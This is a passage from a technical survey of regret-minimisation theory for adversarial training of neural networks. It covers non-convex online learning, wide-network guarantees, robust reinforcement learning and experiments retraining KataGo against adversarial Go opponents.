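Every weight, including those between the values in the table, has a loss of 1 on at least one of the two inputs. An attacker who can predict a deterministic rule can therefore force a regret of at least T/2, as in Hazan's two-option example. Penalising large weights pulls w towards 0, where both attacks succeed. Choosing w = 1 or w = −1 with equal probability reduces the expected loss to 1/2, as in the two-model game. A second neuron would solve the problem in this case, since max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) equals 1 for both inputs.

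Suggala and Netrapalli prove that no deterministic rule can make regret per round vanish for non-convex losses in general. Their attacker uses tent-shaped losses that peak at the deployed model θ_t, such as max(0, 1 − |θ − θ_t|) for θ between −2 and 2. The defender loses 1 in every round. The average loss over all models is at most 0.25 per round, so some fixed model loses at most T/4 over T rounds. A convex loss can't have such a peak, because it can't decrease in both directions from the same model.

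Randomising the choice of θ works only if the attacker can't see which θ was drawn. An attacker who can see it can choose a tent-shaped loss that peaks at that θ. So no rule, including gradient descent, is a strong learner for non-convex losses in general.

A defender can better hide which model it drew by drawing again for every query. Hedge allows this because all its models already exist. The perturbed leader, however, adds noise to the training loss and then refits, so it must train a new network for each draw.

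### Settling for a small gradient

Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, replace ordinary regret with an easier target. If every round brings the same loss, a rule with low ordinary regret must come close to its global minimum, and finding that minimum is NP-hard in general. They ask only that the deployed model have a small gradient. Let F_t be the average loss on the last b attacks. Local regret is

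Σ ‖∇F_t(θ_t)‖².

At the edge of the allowed set, only the part of the gradient along which the model can still move counts. If the full gradient counted, the only flat point could lie in a narrow valley that takes exponentially many gradient evaluations to find.

Their rule resembles fine-tuning on a buffer of recent failures. After each attack, the defender takes gradient steps on the average loss over the last b attacks until the gradient is no longer than δ/b. The next attack then enters the average and the oldest one leaves, which changes the gradient by at most 2L/b, where L is the steepest slope of any loss. The gradient in each round is therefore at most (δ + 2L)/b, and

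local regret ≤ (δ + 2L)² T / b².

With δ = L = 1 and b = 100, the average squared gradient is at most 0.0009. The rule takes on the order of Tb gradient steps, each averaging b gradients. No rule can improve on order T/b². If b = 1, for example, an attacker can choose between the losses θ and −θ by coin toss, and the gradient has length 1 whatever θ the defender chooses.

This rule needs no randomness, and its bound holds even if the attacker sees the deployed model. But a small gradient is weak evidence of a small loss. The defenders at (0, 0) and in the valley both have a local regret of zero, yet the first loses 1 in every round and the second loses 0.5. Hazan and colleagues give a second rule that uses curvature to escape points such as (0, 0), where the loss decreases in some directions, but it does not help the defender in the valley.

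Local regret also has no comparator, so it can't replace ordinary regret in the argument that compares the deployed models with the most robust one. The theory requires gradients that change smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks.

An attacker's memory can also make the problem non-convex. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on repeated games with adaptive opponents, the loss contains products of the defender's strategies in consecutive rounds. One of their methods uses a local version of regret. Another keeps their full measure of regret but assumes an oracle for non-convex minimisation, which they concede may be computationally intractable.

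### The perturbed leader with an oracle

The perturbed leader keeps ordinary regret as its target but needs an optimisation oracle. Let f be the total loss on all recorded attacks and σ a random vector. The oracle returns a model θ̂ that satisfies

f(θ̂) − ⟨σ, θ̂⟩ ≤ min over θ of [f(θ) − ⟨σ, θ⟩] + α + β‖σ‖₁.

Here ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of σ, and α and β limit the oracle's error. A perfect oracle has α = β = 0.

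Agarwal and colleagues showed that the noise keeps successive models close together even if the losses aren't convex. The proof is simplest when the model has one parameter in a range of length D, the losses have slopes of at most L, and the oracle is perfect. The noise σ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/η, and the proof compares the fit before the newest attack with the fit after it.

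1. Increasing σ favours larger values of θ, so neither fit moves down.
2. The newest attack changes the slope of the total loss by at most L. If σ increases by 2L, both fits end up at least as high as the higher of the two was before.
3. An exponential variable that exceeds 2L has the same distribution as σ + 2L. It falls below 2L with a probability of at most 2ηL.
4. The expected distance between the two fits is therefore at most 2ηLD, so one retraining improves the expected loss on the newest attack by at most 2ηL²D.
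5. The noise itself adds at most D/η to the total regret. With η = 1/(L√(2T)), the regret is at most 2√2 LD√T.

For the two-valley loss over 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2,260, while gradient descent loses 5,000. The defender avoids the wrong valley only because the oracle is assumed to find the right one.

With d parameters, Agarwal and colleagues obtained an average regret of order T^(−1/3) times a polynomial in d. Suggala and Netrapalli improved this to order

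d^(3/2) LD / √T + α

when β = 0. Here L is the most that the loss can change when one parameter moves by one unit, and D is the widest range of any parameter. The dependence on T is the best possible. If LD = 1, the first term falls below 1 only after about d³ rounds, leaving out constants. That is a million rounds for 100 parameters and 10^27 for a billion.

The error α is just as serious, because it applies to the total loss. Suppose the defender has recorded 10,000 attacks and retraining leaves the average loss 0.01 above its global minimum. Then α is 100, and a bound of 100 on the average regret is useless when losses lie between 0 and 1. To bring α down to 0.01, retraining would have to get within a millionth of the lowest possible average. A large error can also cancel the effect of the noise, because the oracle may return the same model for almost every σ, which an attacker could then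 predict.

Suggala and Netrapalli consider the oracle reasonable because stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, seems to find approximate global minima fairly quickly in practice. For plain refitting, a defender can sometimes confirm that training has found a global minimum, because no model can do better than a total loss of zero. This check doesn't work once the noise term is added, because nobody knows the lowest value of the total loss minus ⟨σ, θ⟩. The defender must also keep the weights within a fixed range, or the noise term could push them to infinity.

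With fresh noise in each round, the bound covers attackers who have seen every earlier model but not the current round's noise. A variant adds a guess of the next loss before refitting, for instance by assuming that the latest attack will be repeated. Its regret depends on the difference between the guessed and actual losses. If the slope of that difference never exceeds L/10, the first term of the bound shrinks by a factor of ten. This would help against a spammer who keeps making small changes to one template.

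### What an oracle can't do

In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied how much computing time an oracle saves a defender who chooses among N models. The oracle instantly finds the best model for any weighted list of attacks. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Computing time | If N = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from randomly drawn attacks, with the oracle | log N | 100 |
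| Low regret against any attacks, with the oracle | √N | 10^15 |
| Low regret against any attacks, without the oracle | N | 10^30 |

The rule for the second case relies on few models leading near the end. The leader is the model with the lowest total loss so far. The defender picks somewhat more than √N models at random, and with high probability this sample contains one of the last √N models to take the lead. Reweighting the sample keeps regret low until that model leads for the last time. After that, at most √N different models lead, so the defender can reweight the recent leaders instead. A third procedure combines these two reweighting procedures.

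To prove that no rule is much faster, Hazan and Koren place the models at the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each corner has a hidden height, and there is only one peak. The value of the game depends on whether the peak's height is even or odd. When the defender asks the oracle about a set of corners, it returns the highest corner among them and their neighbours. Each call therefore does no more than one step of hill climbing, and earlier work had shown that finding the peak requires checking about 2^(d/2) heights. Up to polynomial factors, the same limit holds for non-convex losses with bounded slopes in d continuous parameters.

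The perturbed leader runs in time polynomial in d, which seems to contradict this result. Agarwal and colleagues explain that their oracle also accepts the linear noise term, whereas Hazan and Koren's does not. They argue that a linear term should not make a non-convex problem harder overall. Adding the term to a network's training loss takes one line of code. The theorem assumes that training then finds the global minimum, but whether it does is an empirical question.

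More recent theory relaxes other parts of the problem. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses a very similar approximate oracle, while *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex* (2026) develops a perturbed-leader method that adapts to the curvature of the losses. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (2026) instead assumes that each loss is linear apart from a non-convex perturbation, and that a budget C limits the perturbations. Regret of order C is then unavoidable. If C grows by 0.05 per round, the guarantee leaves an average regret of order 0.05 however long the game lasts. The result is most relevant to networks that behave almost linearly.

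### Choosing among finished networks

A defender can avoid optimizing a loss that is non-convex in the network's weights by training several networks in advance and then only choosing among them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, did this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for choosing actions by trial and error. Their attacker alters what the agent observes. Each episode has H steps, each worth a reward of at most 1, and regret measures how much less reward the agent earns than the best fixed policy would have earned against the same attackers.

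Liu and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T and depends only polynomially on the numbers of states, actions and steps. This holds even if the attacker can disguise each state as only one other. But the proof relies on pairs of states with very different rewards and consequences, and they note that the result may not apply to small disturbances of a smoothly behaving system, such as a robot.

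Their method, PROTECTED, therefore prepares K policies and adjusts their probabilities with EXP3, using only the reward of the policy it deployed. Its expected regret per episode is at most

2H√(K ln K / T) + gap.

The gap is the largest amount, over all possible attackers, by which the best policy on the list falls short of the best policy overall. For K = 5, the first term is 20% of the maximum reward after 800 episodes and about 6% after 10,000, but the second term doesn't shrink with time. In one example with only two states and two actions, the gap is at least 0.25 for any list of fewer than 2^H policies, or about a million when H is 20 steps.

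PROTECTED builds the list by repeatedly searching for the policy that would beat every mixture of the existing ones by the most against some attacker. It stops when the improvement is below a chosen threshold. In theory, the gap is then below that threshold too, but in practice gradient methods solve each step only approximately.

Liu and colleagues tested lists of five policies on four simulated robots. The table compares the lists' average rewards with those of the best of three earlier methods in each column, both without an attack and under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used.

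| Robot | No attack, earlier methods | No attack, PROTECTED | PA-AD, earlier methods | PA-AD, PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Under the PA-AD attack, the improvement is large for Walker2d and Ant. For Hopper and Halfcheetah, it is smaller than the standard deviation across episodes, which exceeds 700. An earlier method did better against one weaker attack on Halfcheetah. The agent usually found its best policy within 800 episodes, and three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods. Training took about twice as long. The results depend on at least one of the prepared policies being able to withstand the attack the agent faces.

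### Weak attack searches

Low regret leads to a low worst-case loss only if the attacker finds the most damaging attacks. During training, the attacker is a search program. Guha (2023), in *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, bounds the robustness of trained agents by the regret of both sides. In the notation used here, let A_T be the total damage of the best single attack on all T models minus the damage that the search actually did. Then

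max over a of (1/T) Σ ℓ(θ_t, a) ≤ min over θ of r(θ) + R_T / T + A_T / T.

The left side is the worst-case expected loss of a mixture that draws one of the T models at random. If the search is also a no-regret rule, the last term vanishes over time. But a search that increases the loss in small steps can stop at a local maximum in every round, in which case A_T grows in proportion to T.

Suppose model E has a loss of 0.1 under every attack the search finds and 1 under an attack the search always misses. Model F has a loss of 0.2 under the attacks found against E and never more than 0.3 under any attack. As with an attack held in reserve, a defender who keeps E has no regret, although E's worst-case loss is 1 and F's is 0.3. Here A_T / T is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training makes this outcome more likely because it favours models on which the search fails, whether or not they are robust.

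A clear example from the robot experiments involves the training method ATLA-PPO and the attack SA-RL, which come from the same 2021 paper. The table gives the rewards Liu and colleagues measured for ATLA-PPO.

| Robot | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

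For Ant, SA-RL removes 30% of the reward and PA-AD removes 96%. A developer who tested only with SA-RL would have badly overestimated this agent's robustness. SA-RL can work poorly when it has many numbers to alter, and Ant's observations contain 111, compared with 11 for Hopper. A better search might remove more reward than PA-AD.

Guha also identifies problems in which simple searches are reliable. If an agent stores a separate probability for each action in each state, its expected reward has gradient dominance, meaning that any point with a small gradient is close to a global optimum. Gradient descent can then serve as the oracle for both sides, and the shortfall in robustness shrinks at order T^(−1/2). The two-weight network doesn't have this property, because its gradient is zero at (0, 0), where its loss is 1.

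### New networks and new kinds of attack

The comparator is a single model from a fixed set, but developers regularly replace the underlying network with a larger one. The bound for gradient descent depends on distances between weights, and there is no meaningful distance between the old network's weights and the new one's. The defender can restart gradient descent after each replacement and add up the bounds. If k networks are each used for the same number of rounds, the total is GD√(kT), so using ten networks instead of one raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2. This assumes that G and D stay the same, but both may grow with network size.

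The regret bound still holds against new kinds of attack as long as the losses meet its conditions. However, new attacks can affect the step from regret to robustness, because that step uses a fixed limit r(θ) on the damage to each model. Suppose attackers change pixels for 9,000 rounds and then rotate images for 1,000. One model has a loss of 0.1 per round on pixel changes and 1 on rotations, while another has a loss of 0.3 on both. The first model's total loss is 1,900 and the second's is 3,000. A defender who always deploys the first model therefore has no regret, but has a loss of 1 in each of the last 1,000 rounds.

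Hazan and Koren use a variant of Hedge in their proofs that reduces this problem. After each round, it adds a small share of the total weight to every model, so no model's weight gets too close to zero. This keeps expected regret low on every stretch of rounds up to a chosen length. For two models and stretches of 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 247, so the defender in the example would lose at most about 547 in the last 1,000 rounds. The defender still has no guarantee against a kind of attack that nobody has used yet.

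### Assumptions and substitutes

| Assumption | Use in the proofs | Problem for neural networks | Substitute and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is convex in the weights | Gradient steps approach the comparator, and deterministic rules can work | Equivalent settings have bad averages, and gradient descent can stop in a poor valley | Local regret, which promises only small gradients, or random draws that attackers must not see |
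| Gradients and distances have limits | They give G and D in GD√T | Slopes grow with the weights, and distances grow with their number | Restricted weights, with a bound that takes billions of rounds to become useful |
| Retraining finds a global minimum | Refitting and the perturbed leader need it | The problem is NP-hard in general | An assumed oracle with a tiny error, or a choice among finished networks that is only as good as the best of them |
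| The attacker finds the worst attack | Recorded loss equals worst-case loss | Searches can stop at local maxima | An extra term for the search's regret, which the defender can't measure |
| The set of models is fixed | One comparator serves for all rounds | Developers replace their networks | A restart for each network, with a larger total bound |
| The set of attacks is fixed | r(θ) limits the damage in every round | Attackers invent new methods | Low regret on every stretch of rounds, with no guarantee for unseen kinds of attack |

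## Guarantees for very wide networks

The regret bound for online gradient descent fails for neural networks because their losses aren't convex in the weights. But the proof uses convexity only between the deployed models and the comparator. If all of these lie in a region where the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights, the bound holds up to a small error. Very wide networks have such a region around their random starting weights.

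### Why a wide network is almost linear

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(⟨w_r, x⟩).

The sum runs over the neurons. Each a_r is fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the weight vectors w_r. Suppose the input x has length 1 and the activation function σ is smooth, with a slope of at most 1 that changes at a rate of at most C.

If training moves every w_r by R/√m, each neuron's term changes by at most R/m, but the m changes together can move the output by R. But each neuron's slope hardly changes, so a linear approximation differs from the true output by at most CR²/(2√m). With R = 1 and 10,000 neurons, each weight vector moves by 0.01, the output can change by 1, and the error is at most 0.005C. With four neurons, each weight vector must move by 0.5 to allow the same change in output, and the error can reach 0.25C.

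Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, measures how similar the network's gradients are for two inputs.

The usual training losses are convex in the network's output. If the output is almost linear in the weights, the loss is therefore almost convex in them. For a deployed network W and a comparator U in the region,

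ℓ(W, a) − ℓ(U, a) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(W, a), W − U⟩ + κ,

where κ is a small error. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives a regret of at most GD√T + κT. The second term grows in proportion to T, so gradient descent is not strictly a no-regret rule here. Its bound on regret per round tends to κ, which a wider network makes smaller.

Width also removes the problem of G and D growing with the number of weights. In the deep networks that Gao and colleagues studied in 2019, the gradient's length grows like √m, but the region's radius shrinks like 1/√m, so the product GD doesn't depend on the width.

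### A regret bound for adversarial training

Gao and colleagues describe the attack by a perturbation function A(W, x), which returns an allowed alteration of the input x when the network has weights W. It can be a careful gradient search, a crude one-step attack or a rule that changes nothing. For n training examples with labels y_i, the surrogate loss is the average loss under this attack:

L_A(W) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(W, A(W, x_i)), y_i).

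The robust loss L_*(W) is the same average with each example altered in the worst allowed way, so it corresponds to the worst-case loss r(θ).

Standard analyses of gradient descent don't apply to L_A, because a tiny change in the weights may greatly change the attack program's output and make the loss jump. Gao and colleagues avoid this by treating each training step as a round of online learning. Once the altered inputs are fixed, the loss on them is nearly convex in the weights. The bound for gradient descent holds even if the attack depends on the current weights.

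The theorem covers a network with H trained layers of m neurons each, using the ReLU activation. After each gradient step, training projects the weights back onto a region in which every layer's weight matrix is within R/√m of its starting value. Let W_* be the most robust network in this region. With high probability over the random starting weights,

min over t of L_A(W_t) ≤ L_*(W_*) + ε,

provided that the width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and of order d², where d is the number of inputs, and that training runs for about R²H²/ε² steps. The proof has three steps:

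1. Projection keeps the weights inside the region, so the earlier inequality for the squared distance to the comparator holds for W_* with an extra error κ. Summing it over T steps shows that the average of L_A(W_t) exceeds the average loss of W_* on the same altered inputs by at most d_0²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + κ, where η is the step size and d_0 the starting distance to W_*.
2. The attack chose those inputs to fool W_t. They can't cost W_* more than its own worst alterations would, so its loss on them is at most L_*(W_*).
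3. The lowest loss is at most the average, and a suitable choice of η, T and m brings the three error terms in step 1 below ε.

Near-convexity has to hold for every input an attacker might produce, but earlier theory covered only a fixed list of training examples. Gao and colleagues show that a small change to the input has the same effect on the later layers as a small change to the first trained layer. They then cover the sphere of possible inputs with a fine grid and prove the result around every grid point.

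The proof allows the attack program to change from step to step. It therefore also bounds the average loss of a defender who takes one gradient step per round against an adaptive attacker, as long as every alteration stays within the allowed set. If the attacker always finds the worst alteration, L_A equals L_*, and the best of the deployed networks is nearly as robust as W_*.

### The width the theorem requires

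For R = 1, H = 2 and ε = 0.1, the condition R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ gives

2¹⁶ × 10⁷ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹¹ neurons per layer.

The table leaves out constants, which the theorem doesn't specify.

| R | H | ε | Neurons per layer | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10⁷ | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 400 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 900 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40,000 |

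In the second row, each of the two trained weight matrices has about 4.3 × 10²³ entries, and training can move each one by only about a trillionth of its starting length. The powers are large because κ shrinks only like m^(−1/6), so halving κ takes about 64 times the width. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so adversarial training may still work on narrower networks.

R is the hardest quantity to choose. A larger R may bring a more robust network into the region, but doubling R multiplies the required width by 512. The theorem also guarantees little if every network in the region is weak, because L_*(W_*) is then large.

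Gao and colleagues address this for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They assume that no altered input could have come from two examples with different labels, and that the functions generated by the kernel include a robust classifier. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently wide network can be made robust with weights close to its starting weights. For one activation, the square of ReLU, they prove the second assumption from a slightly stronger condition on the data, but the required width grows like 1/ε^(d+1). With ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ neurons for ten inputs and 10⁷⁸⁵ for handwritten digits with 784 pixels.

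In this two-layer case, training doesn't need the projection. The weights start within R of W_*. If they leave a larger region of radius 3R, their distance from W_* has at least doubled. The inequality for the squared distance allows that much growth only if the loss came within ε of L_*(W_*) at an earlier step.

A robust network needs more capacity than an ordinary one, though far less than these theorems require. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of models can label in every possible way. Some networks with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any labels on n points. Gao and colleagues prove that a set of models must have a VC dimension of at least order nd to fit any labels on any n well-separated points in d dimensions and on a small ball around each point.

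The proof uses n/2 clusters placed far apart, each containing d points very close together. Whatever labels the points have, two small balls can separate the positive points in a cluster from the negative ones. Models that can label n balls in every way can therefore label nd/2 points in every way. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values, nd is about 150 million, while n log n is about half a million. A real dataset has only one set of labels, so a network that fits it robustly may need less.

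### Well-separated training data

In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on the number of inputs. They used ordinary ReLU, one trained hidden layer and no projection.

A ReLU neuron's slope changes only when the neuron switches on or off. Zhang and colleagues compare the real network with a "pseudo-network" whose neurons keep their starting on-off pattern for each input, which makes its output exactly linear in the changes to the weights. If each weight vector moves by at most R/m^(2/3), only a fraction of about R/m^(1/6) of the neurons switch for a given input, and the outputs of the two networks differ by at most order R²/m^(1/6) on every input. With R = 1 and m = 10¹² neurons, about 1% of neurons switch.

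They apply the proof for online gradient descent to the pseudo-network and carry the result over to the real one. After about R²/ε² steps,

(1/T) Σ L_A(W_t) ≤ L_*(U) + ε

for every network U whose weight vectors are all within R/m^(2/3) of their starting values. Training doesn't need a projection because each step moves a weight vector so little that even the sum of all the steps stays small.

To show that some U is robust, Zhang and colleagues assume that the training inputs have length 1 and lie at least δ apart. If the attack can move an input by at most ρ, define the separation as

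s = δ(δ − 2ρ).

They then construct a function that works like a lookup table. For each training input x_i, a polynomial in ⟨x_i, x⟩ is close to 1 when x is within ρ of x_i and close to 0 when x is near any other training input. Multiplying each polynomial by its label y_i and summing the results gives nearly the correct label for every altered training input. A wide enough network can approximate this function with weights near their starting values.

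The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/s), where s is the separation. Inputs drawn at random in high dimensions are about 1.22 apart, so with ρ = 0.05 the separation is about 1.4 and the exponent 1/s is about 0.7. If the closest pair of inputs is only 0.2 apart, the separation is 0.02 and the exponent is 50. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues found that very few were too close to another image. A developer could leave those images out and accept errors on them.

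The polynomial width requirement is still very large. The regret part of the proof alone requires a width of at least order n⁸ and at least order (R²/ε)²⁴. For 50,000 examples, n⁸ is about 4 × 10³⁷, and with R = 10 and ε = 0.1, (R²/ε)²⁴ is 10⁷². Zhang and colleagues also note that the width they require stays exponential in 1/s even as the attack's reach shrinks to zero, whereas theory for ordinary training requires only a polynomial width.

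### From the theorems to deployed models

Both theorems guarantee that the best network reached during training has low loss on the training examples against the attack used in training. Like the earlier argument from regret to robustness, they do not bound the loss of the last network.

The restriction to the training attack is more serious. If A changes nothing, L_A is the ordinary training loss, and the theorem gives no guarantee of robustness. A weak search causes the same problem to a lesser degree, as in the tests on the simulated Ant robot. Gao and colleagues leave open whether training against one attack protects a network against a wider family.

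The regret bound extends to new examples, because near-convexity holds for every input on the sphere. But the bound only compares the defender with the network in the region that does best on those examples, and even that network may do badly. The lookup table gives no information about inputs far from the training set. Gao and colleagues add that, in practice, robustness is harder to achieve on new examples than on the training set, and that extra capacity helps much less on new examples.

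Near-linearity also rules out substantial feature learning, which is much of what makes practical networks useful. A network's features are the patterns in the input that its hidden neurons respond to. In this regime, the features barely change from their random starting values, and training mostly changes how the network combines them. Deployed networks learn features that suit their task, which takes larger changes. Developers also usually add layers to improve performance, whereas in Gao and colleagues' theorem more depth only worsens the bound.

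Repeated retraining makes the theory's assumptions even harder to meet. If each round of retraining continues from the previous model, the weights must stay inside the original small region across all rounds. Fine-tuning an existing model starts from trained weights, which don't have the statistical properties that the proofs use. New kinds of attack can also fall outside the allowed set, and L_* doesn't cover those attacks.

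### Networks of any width

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora proved a result that doesn't require near-linearity. It holds for two-layer networks of any width, with any starting weights of limited size, that use leaky ReLU, an activation that keeps a small slope α for negative inputs. They assume that a linear classifier separates the two classes with margin γ and that the attack's reach ρ is smaller than γ, though they concede that such data doesn't require a neural network.

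Mianjy and Arora also analyse the attack search, which the two earlier papers take as given. Let z be the network's output multiplied by the correct label, so that a negative z is an error. The attack normally increases log(1 + e^(−z)) by gradient steps. They increase −log(1 + e^z) instead. Both functions rise as z falls, so the most damaging alteration is the same. But when the network is confidently right, the first function is almost flat and the second is at its steepest, so the search keeps making progress with the second. If some alteration makes the network wrong by a sufficient amount β, the search provably finds one that does comparable damage. In their experiments, the change had no significant effect on the trained models' performance.

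The guarantee covers new examples from the same source as well as the training examples. Some network along the training path has, in expectation, an error rate under attack of at most 2ε, and the number of training steps is of order

1/((γ − ρ)²α²ε²).

For inputs of length at most 1, with γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the full formula gives about 1.1 billion steps for an error rate of 10%.

This error rate counts only attacks that make the network wrong by more than β. Mianjy and Arora show that a developer can make β as small as desired by starting with smaller output weights. But smaller output weights shrink the network's outputs in the same proportion, so the errors that the guarantee doesn't cover are as big as before relative to the largest possible output. The problem disappears when α = 1, but the network is then a linear classifier.

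### Linear classifiers on separable data

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers, for which almost all the difficulties disappear. The classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. The worst alteration of length ρ pushes the input straight against the weights, so nobody has to search for it. If the ordinary loss is f(−y⟨w, x⟩) for an increasing function f, the worst-case loss is

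f(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ρ‖w‖).

This is convex in w whenever f is convex.

Suppose the data has margin γ greater than ρ and inputs of length at most 1. Charles and colleagues train a perceptron on the worst alterations and show that it makes at most (1 + ρ)² / (γ − ρ)² updates, which is also the earlier limit on successful attacks. The defender runs these attacks on its own training examples. When the updates stop, no attack program can fool the final model on any of those examples with an alteration of length less than ρ.

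Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where f(u) = ln(1 + e^u). The average worst-case loss after t gradient steps falls at about (ln t)²/t, faster than the 1/√t rate in the general theory. Once this average is below (ln 2)/n, no attack can succeed on any of the n training examples, because a single success would add at least ln 2 to the total loss.

Their simplest example shows how much the attacks speed up training. The training set is the single point (1, 0) with label +1, and the weights start at (0, 10). Ordinary gradient descent with step size 1 never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t after t steps. Reaching a margin of 0.9 therefore takes about 900 million steps, compared with 13 when training uses the worst alterations of length 0.9. Charles and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern on measurements of iris flowers.

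Even in this setting the retraining rule matters. Suppose the defender refits to all the data and all past attacks, accepting any classifier that makes no errors on them. With just two training points, Charles and colleagues prove that the defender can keep choosing classifiers with a margin of at most b, for any b up to the attack's length, for as many as

½ exp(c(d − 1)b² / (γ + b)²)

rounds, where c is a constant. A space with many dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are far from one another, and the attacks on one poor classifier rule out only classifiers in similar directions. Gradient steps avoid this because each update also moves the weights towards the classifier with the largest margin.

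Charles and colleagues leave open how training behaves when no linear classifier separates the data. The worst-case loss is still convex then, so the √T regret bound applies if the weights and inputs have bounded length. The defender's classifier then approaches the most robust linear classifier available, which may still make many errors.

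## Results of repeated retraining in practice

The theorems for wide networks require networks far wider than anyone deploys, so only experiments can show how well repeated retraining works on practical models. These experiments cover a few rounds rather than thousands. In most of them, retraining stopped attacks the defender had already seen, but new attacks on the retrained model still succeeded.

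### Nine rounds of Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran the retraining loop for nine rounds on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Earlier researchers had trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. It wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to recognise. Go should favour the defender, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary skill to become harder to exploit.

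Here the deployed model is a version of KataGo, an attack is a trained opponent, and the loss is the share of games that the opponent wins. Each round had two steps:

1. The defender trained the previous version further. It played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
2. The attacker trained further by playing against the new version, which stayed fixed. It could query that version's network on any position but could not see the weights.

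The defender still trained on its games from all earlier rounds, so retraining was closer to fitting the whole history than to fitting only the latest attack.

The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. With 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on. It usually beat all the earlier attackers too, even with only 16 visits. But it rarely won every game, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

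New attackers trained against the final version did much better. The ninth attacker won 59% of games when that version used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Two others, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

As with a lagged attacker, an attack fitted to one version usually failed against the next. The alternating defender in the two-model game exploited this lag by returning to an older model. That would not work in Go, because newer attackers also beat older versions. The ninth beat every version in the sequence, even at high visit counts. Choosing a version at random for each game would therefore help little, because mixtures are useful when different models have different weaknesses.

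All nine attackers used variations of the same ring strategy. A person who knows how to beat one variation can almost certainly beat the others, but KataGo had to learn to beat each one separately. Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's type of neural network caused this weakness by training a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer. An attacker fine-tuned against this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program mostly plays opponents that share its weaknesses.

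Some intermediate versions looked more robust than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against their targets at 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker later beat those same targets. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had become stuck on poor strategies during training. A defender who kept the version with the lowest recorded loss would have chosen one tested against a weak attacker.

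Retraining also reduced general skill somewhat. The original 2022 version won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

### Retraining a program in public use

KataGo's developer, David Wu, ran a slower version of the loop on the official program. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The table gives the results of attackers trained against successive versions. The training compute listed for each attacker includes that of any earlier attacker it started from.

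| KataGo version | Months of training on the attacks | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 12 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 17 | 75% | 9% |

The rise from 47% to 75% gives no sign that KataGo was running out of weaknesses. It also doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because the later attackers built on earlier ones and trained for different lengths of time.

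The December 2023 version also had an unrelated flaw. A separate attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker and from the ring attacker in the table's third row to the training data. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker won none of 200 games.

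Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Starting from an earlier attacker, this training took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), and they stopped while the attacker was still improving. KataGo's training between the December and May versions had taken about 8,000 GPU-days, mostly for ordinary play.

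### Keeping resistance to old attacks

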